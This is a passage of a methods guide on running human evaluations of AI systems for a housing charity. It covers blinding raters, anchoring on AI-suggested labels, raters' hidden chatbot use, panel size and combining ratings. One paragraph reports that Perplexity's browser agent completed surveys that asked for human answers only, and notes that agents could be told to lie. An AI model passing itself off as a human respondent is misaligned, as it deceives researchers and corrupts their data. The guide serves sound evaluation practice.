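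Requiring raters to give evidence for factual verdicts is probably the most useful way to stop confident wording from swaying them. Hosking and colleagues told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google but only required a yes or no, and the raters still missed many errors. The charity's brief has a similar weakness. Advisers have to copy out the faulty sentence when they find a serious error but don't have to provide anything when they accept an answer, so accepting is less work.

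People may already lean towards accepting the text they judge. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested whether programmers could tell if AI-written statements about what code does were correct. They recognised 73.9% of the correct statements but 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong, so raters may not tick the "unsure" box in the charity's brief for the verdicts that need checking.

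Advisers should also give evidence for each acceptance, so that both verdicts take equal effort. They could copy the claim that would do the most harm if it were false and name the law or official guidance that confirms it. At three minutes an answer, this adds ten hours for an adviser who rates all 200. The charity could save time by requiring it only for answers that state a deadline, a sum of money or a legal right. None of these studies tested whether this improves accuracy, so the charity should first try it on a small set of answers with planted errors.

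Looking up the claims in an answer won't reveal what it has left out. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of explanations that had none.

Advisers could therefore read the tenant's question first and list the facts that a safe answer must include. The same list works for both systems' answers, so this takes a few minutes per question. But having a list may make advisers too strict. When the researchers asked an AI checker specifically about omissions, it found 90% of them but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. People may react differently, but the charity should let advisers accept an answer that omits something on their list if they can explain why the tenant would still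 be safe.

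## Keeping raters blind to the source and independent of AI suggestions

Length, tone and order can sway raters even when they don't know a text's source. Knowing or guessing the source can also sway them. If the charity's advisers hear that B is the expensive new system, some may trust its answers more, while others may look harder for faults because they fear for their jobs. Blinding means keeping information about the source from raters.

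### What to hide, and from whom

Raters shouldn't see the systems' names or anything else that suggests which system is supposed to be better, such as the labels "current assistant" and "upgrade", prices, release dates or places in public rankings. If human advisers wrote some of the answers, raters shouldn't know which ones.

The charity should also hide the result it hopes for from raters, in conversation as well as in the invitation and the brief. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) describes a similar precaution. Three students who checked AI answers knew their work would go into a research paper, but not what the paper was about.

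Each answer should have its own random code instead of the letter A or B. If A always stands for the same system, an adviser who has just rejected three of A's answers may expect the fourth to be bad. The colleague who keeps the list of codes should have no contact with the advisers until the rating is over. Whoever settles disputes or excludes raters should also see only the codes, because that person could unintentionally bias the result.

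### Rating a system after using it

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much a system's reputation affects the people who use it. They recruited 162 Americans through Prolific and had each work with one of six AI models. Participants first read a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of participants, a better model for another third, and a worse one for the rest. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might believe it was GPT-5.

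Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, draft a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, people who had read about a better model rated their model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read about a worse one gave theirs 4.79. Afterwards, both groups' impressions had moved towards the model's real ability, but part of the gap remained. Differences in model quality can't explain the remaining gap, because people who had read the flattering description had, on average, used weaker models.

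The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, and the model's description had no significant effect. However, GPT-5's scores for the work correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.30), and the human raters' scores correlated no better with one another, so a small effect of the description could have gone unnoticed. People's impressions varied with whether the model had met their expectations, and hardly at all with how good their work was.

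These results concern opinions of a whole system after a session of use. Participants wrote their own requests and so saw different outputs, and nobody rated the same text under two descriptions. The charity therefore can't use the study to estimate how far B's reputation would change an adviser's verdict on a single answer. Morabito and colleagues extend their warning to the votes on Chatbot Arena, but Arena's voters see the models' names only after voting, so reputation could affect their votes only if they recognised a model from its answers.

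The study applies more directly if the charity launches B and surveys tenants a month later. The charity can't hide a new assistant from the people who use it, but it can avoid advertising it as a breakthrough. It could also ask tenants, before they first use B, what they expect, then check whether their satisfaction merely reflects those expectations. Morabito and colleagues recommend measuring expectations wherever blinding is impossible.

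They also checked for careless or automated participation without knowing which description each person had read, and replaced ten people before analysing any results.

### Human and AI labels on the same text

To get evidence on single texts, researchers can keep the words the same and change only the label. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. The study paired 30 of his versions, in English translation, with versions by GPT-4. Each of 556 people saw five pairs and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style.

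| Labels | Share choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Reversed, so that the AI passage appeared to be Queneau's | 61.5% |

Haverals and Martin report a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards text labelled human, measured as the gap between reversed and correct labels. An evaluator who forgets to remove correct labels should expect a smaller shift, since correct labels lowered the AI share by 7.5 points compared with unlabelled passages. That was still enough to remove the AI passages' small lead.

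The effect differed between styles. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. Twelve of the 31 people who saw the correct labels chose that version, compared with 6 of the 33 who thought it was Queneau's. This reversal could be due to chance, but labels may matter less when raters can check a text against a clear rule. If so, labels would affect the charity's advisers less on notice periods than on judgement calls.

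Thirteen AI judges shifted by 34.3 points on the same task, so the charity should also hide labels from any AI judge it uses.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of author labels on readers' ratings. Their analysis covered 254 Americans, who each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers saw a line above the story naming Claude as the author, some saw one naming "J. Taylor", supposedly an American writer, and the rest saw no author line. They scored creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story from 1 to 7. The combined scores averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no author line, and the differences were not significant.

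### Why the label experiments differ

The two results may not conflict. In Todasco and Cesare's study, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the human and AI labels runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 points, which is compatible with no penalty for AI authorship but also with a noticeable one. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small effects.

The pairwise design also makes the effect of a label look larger. Suppose raters score any text 0.2 points lower when it is labeled as AI-written than when it is labeled as human-written. If two texts are equally good, the AI text scores 0.2 points below the human text with correct labels and 0.2 points above it with reversed labels. Swapping the labels therefore changes the gap by 0.4 points, twice the label's effect on a single text.

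Seeing both labels together may also encourage people to compare the authors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which readers trusted AI text less when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI writing. Haverals and Martin's readers saw one of each in every pair, while Todasco and Cesare's read a single story.

Haverals and Martin showed their human readers Queneau's name beside a chatbot's, so part of the 13.7 points may be respect for a celebrated author, a reputation "J. Taylor" did not have. They repeated the test with neutral labels such as "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but only in AI judges.

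Readers' attitudes may have hidden an effect in the short-fiction study. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried the AI label, while those who liked AI were not. An average can look flat if a label pushes readers in different directions. Alternatively, many readers may have barely noticed the author line. Todasco and Cesare excluded the 43 of 300 recruits who couldn't say afterwards who the author was supposed to be, so forgetting can't explain the result. But others may have remembered the name without giving it much thought.

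The two experiments differ in all these ways, so they can't show which difference matters most. The charity can remove the labels without waiting for an answer, because doing so takes almost no effort.

However, if the charity's website will tell tenants that an AI system wrote the advice, blind raters will lack information that real tenants will have. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites 13 experiments, with a total of more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. The charity could use unlabelled answers to choose between A and B, then show the winner's answers to two new groups of tenants, one with the website's notice and one without. The second test would show whether the notice makes tenants less willing to act on sound advice.

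### When the style gives the source away

Raters can sometimes recognise a system without being told its name. In GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI and professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from filenames but deliberately left the style and content unchanged. They note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. These are habits of 2025 models, so a charity testing newer systems would have to look for different habits.

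Replacing system names with random codes can't prevent an adviser from recognizing a source by its style. While rating 200 answers, an adviser may notice that one source always ends with a cheerful offer of further help. If its first few answers were poor, the adviser may distrust every later answer that ends the same way.

Leaving out the author's name doesn't stop raters from assuming that a person or an AI wrote the text. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long a story had taken to write. The typical estimate was 148 minutes when the story was labelled as human-written, 6 minutes when it was labelled as AI-written and 75 minutes when no author was given. Many readers in the last group probably assumed a person had written it. Raters who know they are testing AI systems might assume an AI did.

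A common way to hide a text's source from raters is to give every text the same format. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025) had three blood cancer specialists judge answers from five AI systems to 50 clinical questions. They removed names, metadata and formatting, then put every answer in the same font and layout. No specialist reported recognising a system.

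Such silence is weak evidence, because people may recognise a style without mentioning it. The best-rated system came from HopeAI, where some of the researchers work. It combined evidence from clinical trials statistically, so its answers may have stood out despite the uniform formatting. They may also have been rated highest because that method made them better, and uniform formatting can't separate the two explanations.

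The charity can choose between several remedies, each with its own cost.

| Remedy | What it conceals | What it may distort |
|---|---|---|
| Delete names and self-references | Direct clues, such as a system naming itself | If raters judge whether an answer admits that it comes from an AI, deletion removes the evidence |
| Use one format for all answers | Differences in fonts, headings and bold type | Steps and warnings may become harder to follow, and the wording still gives clues |
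| Rewrite every answer in one style | Most habits of wording | The rewriter may change the advice, and the ratings then describe texts that no tenant will see |
| Ask raters to guess the source | Nothing, but it measures how much has leaked | Raters may start looking for clues if the question comes too early |

Rewriting is the most thorough remedy but also the riskiest, because an editor who makes B's awkward answer clear has removed a real fault. Using a language model as the editor doesn't solve this. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that even light editing by a language model can alter a text's meaning. If advisers already see plain text, deleting names is probably enough, provided the charity also tests for leaks.

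To run the test, the charity could show people two sample answers from each system, marked "1" and "2", and ask which system wrote each of 20 more answers. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Because people learn to notice style by taking the test, the charity should use advisers outside the panel or run it after the rating is over.

A good score shows that advisers could have recognised the systems, but it doesn't show that recognition changed their ratings. The charity could also ask its panel which system they thought was the new one, but an adviser who likes an answer may assume that it came from the new system. Comparing the ratings of advisers who guessed right and wrong could therefore suggest a bias that isn't there.

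### Suggested verdicts from an AI model

Raters can also lose their independence when the rating form shows them an AI model's verdicts. Evaluators may show these to save time, asking raters to approve or correct them.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice with 410 people, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main part of the experiment used 200 excerpts from New York about health and vaccination, and 20 possible labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people worked on each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some people saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

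| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66 to 79 |

People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers but didn't work faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. The note about AI didn't stop people from following the suggestions, so disclosure is a poor safeguard.

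Schroeder and colleagues then treated the majority labels as gold data and scored GPT-4 against them. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that match the gold labels with the share of the gold labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the whole improvement came from the change in the gold labels. A second model, Llama 3.1, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

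The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn about New Yorkers. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone had based a decision on data, while people shown GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

Some of the suggestions may have been right. The excerpts had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't distinguish people who corrected an oversight from people who simply accepted the model's suggestion. The higher score is still unreliable, because a model shouldn't influence the answers it is scored against. The suggestions also raise agreement between people, as any shared influence does.

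Experts seem to follow AI suggestions less closely. *Beyond Prompts* includes a small study in which professional translators marked the errors in 600 translated passages, then marked them again after reading an AI report. They marked an average of 5.60 errors per passage before reading the report and 7.04 after, while the AI reports listed 8.09. The average accuracy score they gave fell from 76.6 to 72.3 out of 100. The translators might have found some of the extra errors on a second reading anyway, and nobody checked whether those errors were real.

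The charity could still use an AI checker to find errors that its advisers missed. Each adviser should first record a verdict alone, and the form should lock it. The adviser then sees the checker's list and may add a second verdict with a reason. The charity should do this for both systems' answers, check any new errors against the law, and publish the results from before and after advisers saw the list. The checker should not be built on the same model as A or B.

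### Raters who use AI without saying so

A rater can also get suggestions from an AI model privately. An adviser who asks a chatbot whether an answer is correct may give the charity the chatbot's verdict as their own. If the same model wrote the answer, it is evaluating its own output.

For the charity's tenants, the problem is worse. They have to write what they would do after reading an answer, and a chatbot can understand an answer that would confuse a tenant. Suppose that 61% of tenants understand A's answers and 78% understand B's, and that a chatbot always understands both. If 8% of the responses come from chatbots, the measured rates are about 64% and 80%. If 84% come from chatbots, the rates are about 94% and 96%, and the difference between the systems almost disappears.

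Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 Americans a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. The researchers suspected AI use when someone copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text as often as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. By these signs, 8% of participants on Prolific had used AI, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

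The Prolific figure is only four people out of 50, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 18%. On Mechanical Turk, about 41% of participants had closely related network addresses, which may point to an organised group. The survey didn't ask anyone to rate generated text. But the gap between the two websites is far too large to be due to chance, and an evaluator who can choose should avoid Mechanical Turk.

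Researchers often miss workers' AI use or aren't sure whether they have seen it. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. The others may have had workers who didn't use AI, or may not have checked.

### How well detection works

Xu and Malkin had no gold data on who had used AI, so they could only compare one imperfect sign with another. Two researchers read the answers and judged which looked AI-written. Copy-and-paste records or the participants' own admissions supported 80% of the researchers' suspicions. But the researchers also accepted 11 participants whom those signs had flagged, and nobody knows which method was right about them.

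Speed is a particularly doubtful sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 had taken unusually fast completion as evidence. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not significant. Removing only the fastest raters would have missed many of them. Automatic detectors aren't a good substitute, because Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that no method can yet reliably separate human from AI-assisted answers of this kind.

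Even a fairly good detector flags many innocent people when AI use is rare. Suppose 16 of 200 tenants (8%) use a chatbot, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of honest tenants. It will flag about 13 chatbot users and nine honest tenants, so about two in five flags will be false.

Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent AI use. On Prolific, they asked one group to promise not to use AI, and the suspected rate was 0%, compared with 8% without the promise. With 50 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but the request is easy to add. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting for another group. Suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

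AI agents that operate a web browser can now fill in a survey without a person typing anything. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three such agents. Gemini's refused every time. Claude's and Perplexity's together completed 63 surveys and reported AI use in 61. When the survey asked for human answers only, Claude's agent refused all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's completed seven. Someone could still instruct an agent to lie. Claude's agent also entered its answers without triggering the paste records that had exposed other users.

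All these checks rely on written answers or on records of how people entered them. A rater who reads a chatbot's verdict and then clicks "4" leaves almost no trace. Agreement statistics may not help either. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes using Krippendorff's alpha to test whether a model's labels can blend in with those of a group of people. A check for raters with unusually low agreement would miss any model that passed this test.

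The charity's best protection against AI use is to watch some of the rating. Tenants could rate the answers in the waiting room on the charity's tablets, with a staff member nearby who doesn't know which system wrote them. This would exclude people who can't travel, so the charity could let others take part from home and compare the two groups. If the home group understands both systems' answers much better, AI use is one possible reason, though they may also have had more time.

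The brief should say exactly which tools advisers may use. It should allow legal databases, which are a normal part of checking an answer, but not a chatbot's opinion of the answer. Many search engines now put an AI summary above their results, so advisers should go directly to the statute or official guidance. The form can ask at the end whether they used AI for any verdict, with a promise that a truthful answer won't affect their pay.

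If the form records pasting, the charity should tell raters beforehand. It should write its exclusion rule before the first rating arrives and require more than one sign of AI use, because some people draft their answers in another program and paste them in. Whoever applies the rule should not see how the rater judged A and B. The charity should publish the result with and without the suspected raters.

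## How many raters are needed and how to combine their ratings

Even when raters work independently and can't tell which system wrote a text, a system's average score depends partly on which raters and questions the charity happened to choose. More ratings reduce this uncertainty, but adding raters and adding texts reduce it by different amounts.

### What extra texts and extra raters add

The simplest design to analyse is a crossed one, in which every rater judges every text. Three things then make a system's mean score vary from one evaluation to the next. Some texts are better than others, and some raters are more generous than others. A remainder covers everything else, such as one rater's reaction to one particular text, or a careless slip. With T texts and R raters, the variance of the mean score (the square of its standard error) is:

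variance of the mean = text variance / T + rater variance / R + remainder / (T × R)

Suppose that tenants' clarity scores have variances of 0.4 for texts, 0.2 for raters and 0.6 for the remainder. With 100 texts and three raters, the variance of the mean is:

0.4 / 100 + 0.2 / 3 + 0.6 / 300 = 0.004 + 0.067 + 0.002 = 0.073

The square root, 0.27, is the standard error. It is the typical distance between the charity's result and the mean it would get from an unlimited number of similar raters and texts.

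| Texts | Raters | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 3 | 900 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 9 | 900 | 0.16 |
| 33 | 9 | 297 | 0.19 |

Tripling the texts takes as many ratings as tripling the raters but barely reduces the variance, because over 90% of the original variance comes from having only three raters. The last row shows that the charity could reduce the variance more, without any extra ratings, by having nine people judge 33 texts each.

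If an analyst treated the 300 ratings as independent, the standard error would be the square root of the total variance, 1.2, divided by 300. That gives 0.06, less than a quarter of the correct figure. The estimate is too small because a generous rater raises 100 scores together, so those scores contain much less information than 100 scores from different people.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this mistake. They simulated comparisons between two AI models that label text, drawing on real ratings by people whose identities the datasets had kept. In one dataset, 123 people had all judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in the models' accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who had given each rating, and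 0.045 when it kept track. (A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.)

In another dataset, the same few people rated all 20 comments in a batch, as often happens online. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tested only a few totals, so the fivefold increase is approximate.

Raters aren't the main source of uncertainty in every task, and extra texts can sometimes make up for a missing rater. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimates that a single human rater would need students' essays on at least four prompts of each type to reach the target reliability, while two raters would need only two of each type.

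The charity can estimate its own variances from a pilot in which several people judge the same 20 or so texts. With only five people, the estimate of rater variance will be very rough, so the charity should also work out what happens if the true variance is twice as large.

### Giving both systems to the same raters

The charity mainly wants to know the difference between A and B, and a crossed design has a further advantage here. Averaged over many texts, one rater's scores are roughly:

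mean for A = quality of A + leniency + taste for A

mean for B = quality of B + leniency + taste for B

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the rater's leniency, which is the same in both, but not the rater's taste. An adviser who dislikes B's chatty tone may mark down all of B's answers, and more answers from the charity won't change that. Adding raters reduces the effect of one person's taste, as long as the others don't share it.

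Now suppose each rater sees only one system. A lenient rater, who scores everything half a point too high, judges system A, and a severe rater, who scores everything half a point too low, judges system B. If both systems deserve 3.5, A will average 4.0 and B 3.0, so A leads by a full point with no real difference between them. Adding texts only makes this wrong result look more certain. If both raters had judged both systems, each system would have averaged 3.5.

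With larger panels, random assignment is unlikely to give one system all the lenient raters, but it still wastes information. To see how much, suppose that 0.15 of the rater variance comes from general leniency and 0.05 from preference for a particular system. Suppose also that half of the text variance comes from questions that are equally hard for both systems. Each design below uses 600 ratings, with three for every answer.

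| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Three raters judge only A, and three others judge only B | 0.38 |
| Three raters judge all 200 answers | 0.20 |
| Six raters each judge both answers to 50 of the 100 questions | 0.16 |

The third design is best because raters' leniency still cancels out and the charity averages over six people's tastes instead of three. It also halves each person's work, although the charity has to train more people. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the general formula for these calculations. The formula omits general leniency when only the ranking matters and includes it when the level of the score matters, as with the charity's 5% limit.

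Tenants need a slightly different arrangement, in which each tenant judges answers from both systems but never two answers to the same question. Someone who has read A's answer about deposits may understand B's only because they learned the rules from A's. If half the tenants get A's answer to a given question and the other half get B's, differences in leniency still cancel out.

### Correcting for severity afterwards

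A balanced plan can fall apart when an adviser drops out halfway or finishes only A's answers. The charity can then use a statistical model to estimate the raters' severity and the systems' quality together. The simplest is a mixed model:

score = overall average + system + question + rater + remainder

The model treats the raters as a sample from a larger population. If a rater has scored only a few answers, the model pulls its estimate of that rater's severity towards the average, since a few high scores may be due to chance.

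Many-facet Rasch models do a similar job for scales with ordered steps:

log-odds of scoring k rather than k − 1 = quality of the answer − severity of the rater − difficulty of step k

A mixed model for scores treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The Rasch model estimates the difficulty of each step from the data. Some versions estimate the steps separately for each rater, which helps if one adviser almost never awards a 5 but otherwise scores like everyone else.

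Both corrections depend on overlap between raters. If the lenient rater has seen only A and the severe one only B, and their averages are 4.0 and 3.0, the one-point difference could equally come from the systems or from the raters. The software may still print an estimate, but it comes from the model's assumptions rather than from the ratings.

The analyst can separate the two explanations only if both raters judge some of the same answers. Suppose they share 20, and the lenient rater scores these a point higher on average. The analyst can then subtract a point from the lenient rater's scores. But with the remainder variance of 0.6 from earlier, the standard error of that gap is about 0.24, so 20 shared answers give only a rough correction. With 80, the standard error would be about 0.12.

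Not every pair of raters has to rate the same answers. If the first and second raters have 20 answers in common, and the second and third have another 20 in common, the analyst can compare the first and third indirectly, with a standard error of about 0.35. The error grows with each link, so long chains are unreliable, and it is better to give all raters some of the same answers. These common answers should come from both systems. If they all came from A, a rater who particularly likes A would look lenient in general.

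The correction sometimes makes little difference. Physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the overall rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. The models also assume that a rater's severity stays the same, so they can't correct for a panel that grew stricter while it moved from A to B.

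### How many ratings to collect

Past practice varies too widely to be a good guide. *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation* (González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 89 papers that used a median of 100 texts, with a range from two to 5,400. The paper also uses three raters' scores to test how few of 273 computer-written weather reports would give the same result as the full set. This method can show that some of the texts were unnecessary, but not whether three raters were enough, because reusing their scores can't show what a fourth person would have thought.

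It is better to start from the smallest difference that would change the decision. If tenants choose between A and B in pairs, the charity can work out how many choices would give it an 80% chance of detecting a real preference at the usual 5% significance level:

number of choices ≈ 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the share of choices that the better system would win in the long run. The formula gives about 200 choices if p is 60%, 780 if it is 55% and 4,900 if it is 52%. These figures assume that every choice comes from a different person and a different question, so a real evaluation will usually need more.

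*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that many comparisons of AI models are too small to detect the differences they are meant to measure. According to the paper, a human evaluation isn't reliable evidence for or against an improvement unless it is backed by a pilot, a calculation like the one above or an equivalent argument. Readers often take "no significant difference" in a small study to mean that two systems are equally good, but the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

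The charity's two claims need very different numbers of raters. In the earlier example, tenants knew what to do next after 61% of A's answers and 78% of B's. Suppose 60 tenants had each read five answers from each system, giving 300 responses per system. If the responses were independent, the standard error of the 17-point gap would be 3.7 points. Responses from the same tenant or about the same question may be related, but even if this doubled the standard error, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

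The advisers' result is much less certain, because serious errors are rare. On 100 questions, they found serious errors in 4% of A's answers and 9% of B's. The standard error of that five-point gap is about 3.5 points, so the systems may be equally safe. The charity would need about 380 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. It is also uncertain whether A meets the pass mark, since its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 9.8%.

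To be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 5%, the charity would need to find none in 59 answers, or no more than four in 181. This assumes that advisers identify every error correctly. Adding questions helps more here than it did for clarity scores, but the charity still needs several advisers to learn how much the result depends on their standards.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. They summarise simulations from *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote. The simulations used five datasets and tested different ways of dividing a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. For every dataset, at least one way of comparing two models worked with 1,000 ratings or fewer,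 almost always with more than ten raters per item. Comparisons based on the majority vote generally benefited from more items, while those based on the full range of opinion benefited from more raters.

The charity shouldn't adopt 1,000 ratings as a target, because the simulations tested how closely models' labels matched human ones, whereas the charity is comparing systems that write text. The number of ratings needed also depends on the size of the difference between the systems. In the newer simulations, Pandita, Welty and colleagues changed a fixed share of the weaker model's labels at random. When that share fell from 30% to 20%, a comparison based on the range of opinion in the chatbot dataset needed 2,500 ratings instead of 1,000. A comparison based on accuracy needed 5,000 ratings at 30%, and even 50,000 were not enough at 20%.

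### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

After collecting the ratings, the charity has to combine them. A simple average or majority vote gives every rater the same weight, even if one is much more accurate than the others. If the questions have correct answers, the charity can estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing any of them.

Suppose three raters answer the same yes-or-no questions about whether a statement of law is correct. They agree in pairs on 74%, 66% and 62% of the items. If two raters' errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

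agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two raters' accuracies, which for now are the same for true and false statements. Let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The equation then becomes much simpler:

2 × agreement − 1 = d₁ × d₂

| Raters | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | d₁ × d₂ = 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | d₁ × d₃ = 0.32 |
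| 2 and 3 | 62% | d₂ × d₃ = 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only the first rater:

d₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64, so d₁ = 0.8

Therefore d₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and d₃ = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. Since p = (1 + d) / 2, the three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

The equations have a second solution, in which all three values of d are negative and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. It exists because three raters who are nearly always wrong agree with each other as often as three who are nearly always right. The analyst has to rule out the second solution by assuming that the raters do better than chance.

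With these accuracies, a majority of the three raters would be right 90.2% of the time, barely more often than the first rater alone. When the second and third outvote the first, the odds that they are right are (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.7 / 0.3) / (0.9 / 0.1), or about 1.04 to 1, assuming that true and false statements are equally common. That is little better than chance, so the charity should look up the law. When all three agree, they are right about 99% of the time.

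The estimates need many items. With 100 items, an agreement rate of 62% has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the last pair had agreed on 57% of items instead, the formula would have given the first rater an impossible accuracy of 102%.

Dawid and Skene developed the standard general method for combining ratings in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The analyst starts with provisional answers, such as the majority votes, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. The analyst then uses the error rates to improve the answers, giving accurate raters more weight, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. The method can handle several categories and raters who skipped some items.

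It can also estimate separate error rates for good and bad answers, so the charity can see what share of the bad answers each adviser catches and what share of the good ones each wrongly rejects. The charity needs both rates because, if 5% of answers contain a serious error, an adviser who accepts everything will be 95% accurate but catch none of the errors. With three raters and yes-or-no verdicts, this version has seven unknowns and seven independent pieces of information, which leaves none to test its assumptions. A fourth rater adds eight pieces of information and only two unknowns.

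Anthropologists had a similar problem when they asked people about their own culture without knowing the answers themselves. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder assumed that people either know their culture's answer to a question or guess. The probability that someone knows the answer is called their competence. For yes-or-no questions, this is the d in the calculation above, so the three raters have competences of 80%, 60% and 40%.

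Cultural consensus theory, as this approach became known, includes a check that all raters are drawing on the same set of answers. If they are, one factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement among them. A strong second factor suggests that the panel contains groups with different beliefs, such as advisers trained in two traditions. Even when the panel passes this check, the method identifies only what the group believes, and a whole profession can share a mistake.

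### How a shared bias makes raters look accurate

The calculation fails if raters make the same errors for the same reason. Suppose 20 of 100 statements are false but sound so authoritative that all three raters accept them. On the other 80, the raters err independently, with the same accuracies as before.

The raters now agree on all 20 misleading statements, so the first two raters' overall agreement is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.74 = 79.2%. The other two pairs agree on 72.8% and 69.6%. Putting these figures into the same equations gives the estimates below.

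| Rater | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 72% |
| 2 | 85% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 56% |

The shared bias lowered every rater's true accuracy but raised every estimate of it. A unanimous verdict would look like very strong evidence, even though all three raters are wrong about all 20 misleading statements. Adding a fourth rater with the same weakness would make the results look even better. The same problem would arise if raters all consulted the same chatbot, or if advisers had all learned an outdated rule in the same office.

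Using these methods to screen raters can make the problem worse. If only one adviser checks the statute and rejects the authoritative statements, that adviser will disagree with everyone else and receive a low estimated accuracy. The charity should check a few disputed verdicts before it drops or discounts anyone. It can also recruit advisers with different training, who are less likely to make the same mistakes, but the ratings alone can't prove that their errors are independent.

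### When to stop assuming a single answer

These methods treat every disagreement as somebody's error. That is reasonable for a factual question like a notice period, but not for a judgement call like the damp wall. Such a model would have given Psychiatrist C, who scored boundaries much lower than the other two psychiatrists, a low competence estimate for holding a different view of good care.

A form that allows only one choice can hide whether advisers disagree. Suppose ten advisers have to pick the best advice about the damp wall, and six choose going to the council while four choose writing to the landlord again. The six may think another letter would be a mistake, or all ten may find both options reasonable. The form records a six-to-four split either way, but an answer recommending a letter is unacceptable to most of the advisers in the first case and to none in the second.

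Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters must pick a single option, an analyst can't recover the set of options they find reasonable, even if nobody makes careless errors. The form has to let raters say that more than one option is reasonable. This also saved money in their simulations of replacing human raters with AI judges, where one rating per item on such a form identified good judges as well as three ratings per item on a forced-choice form.

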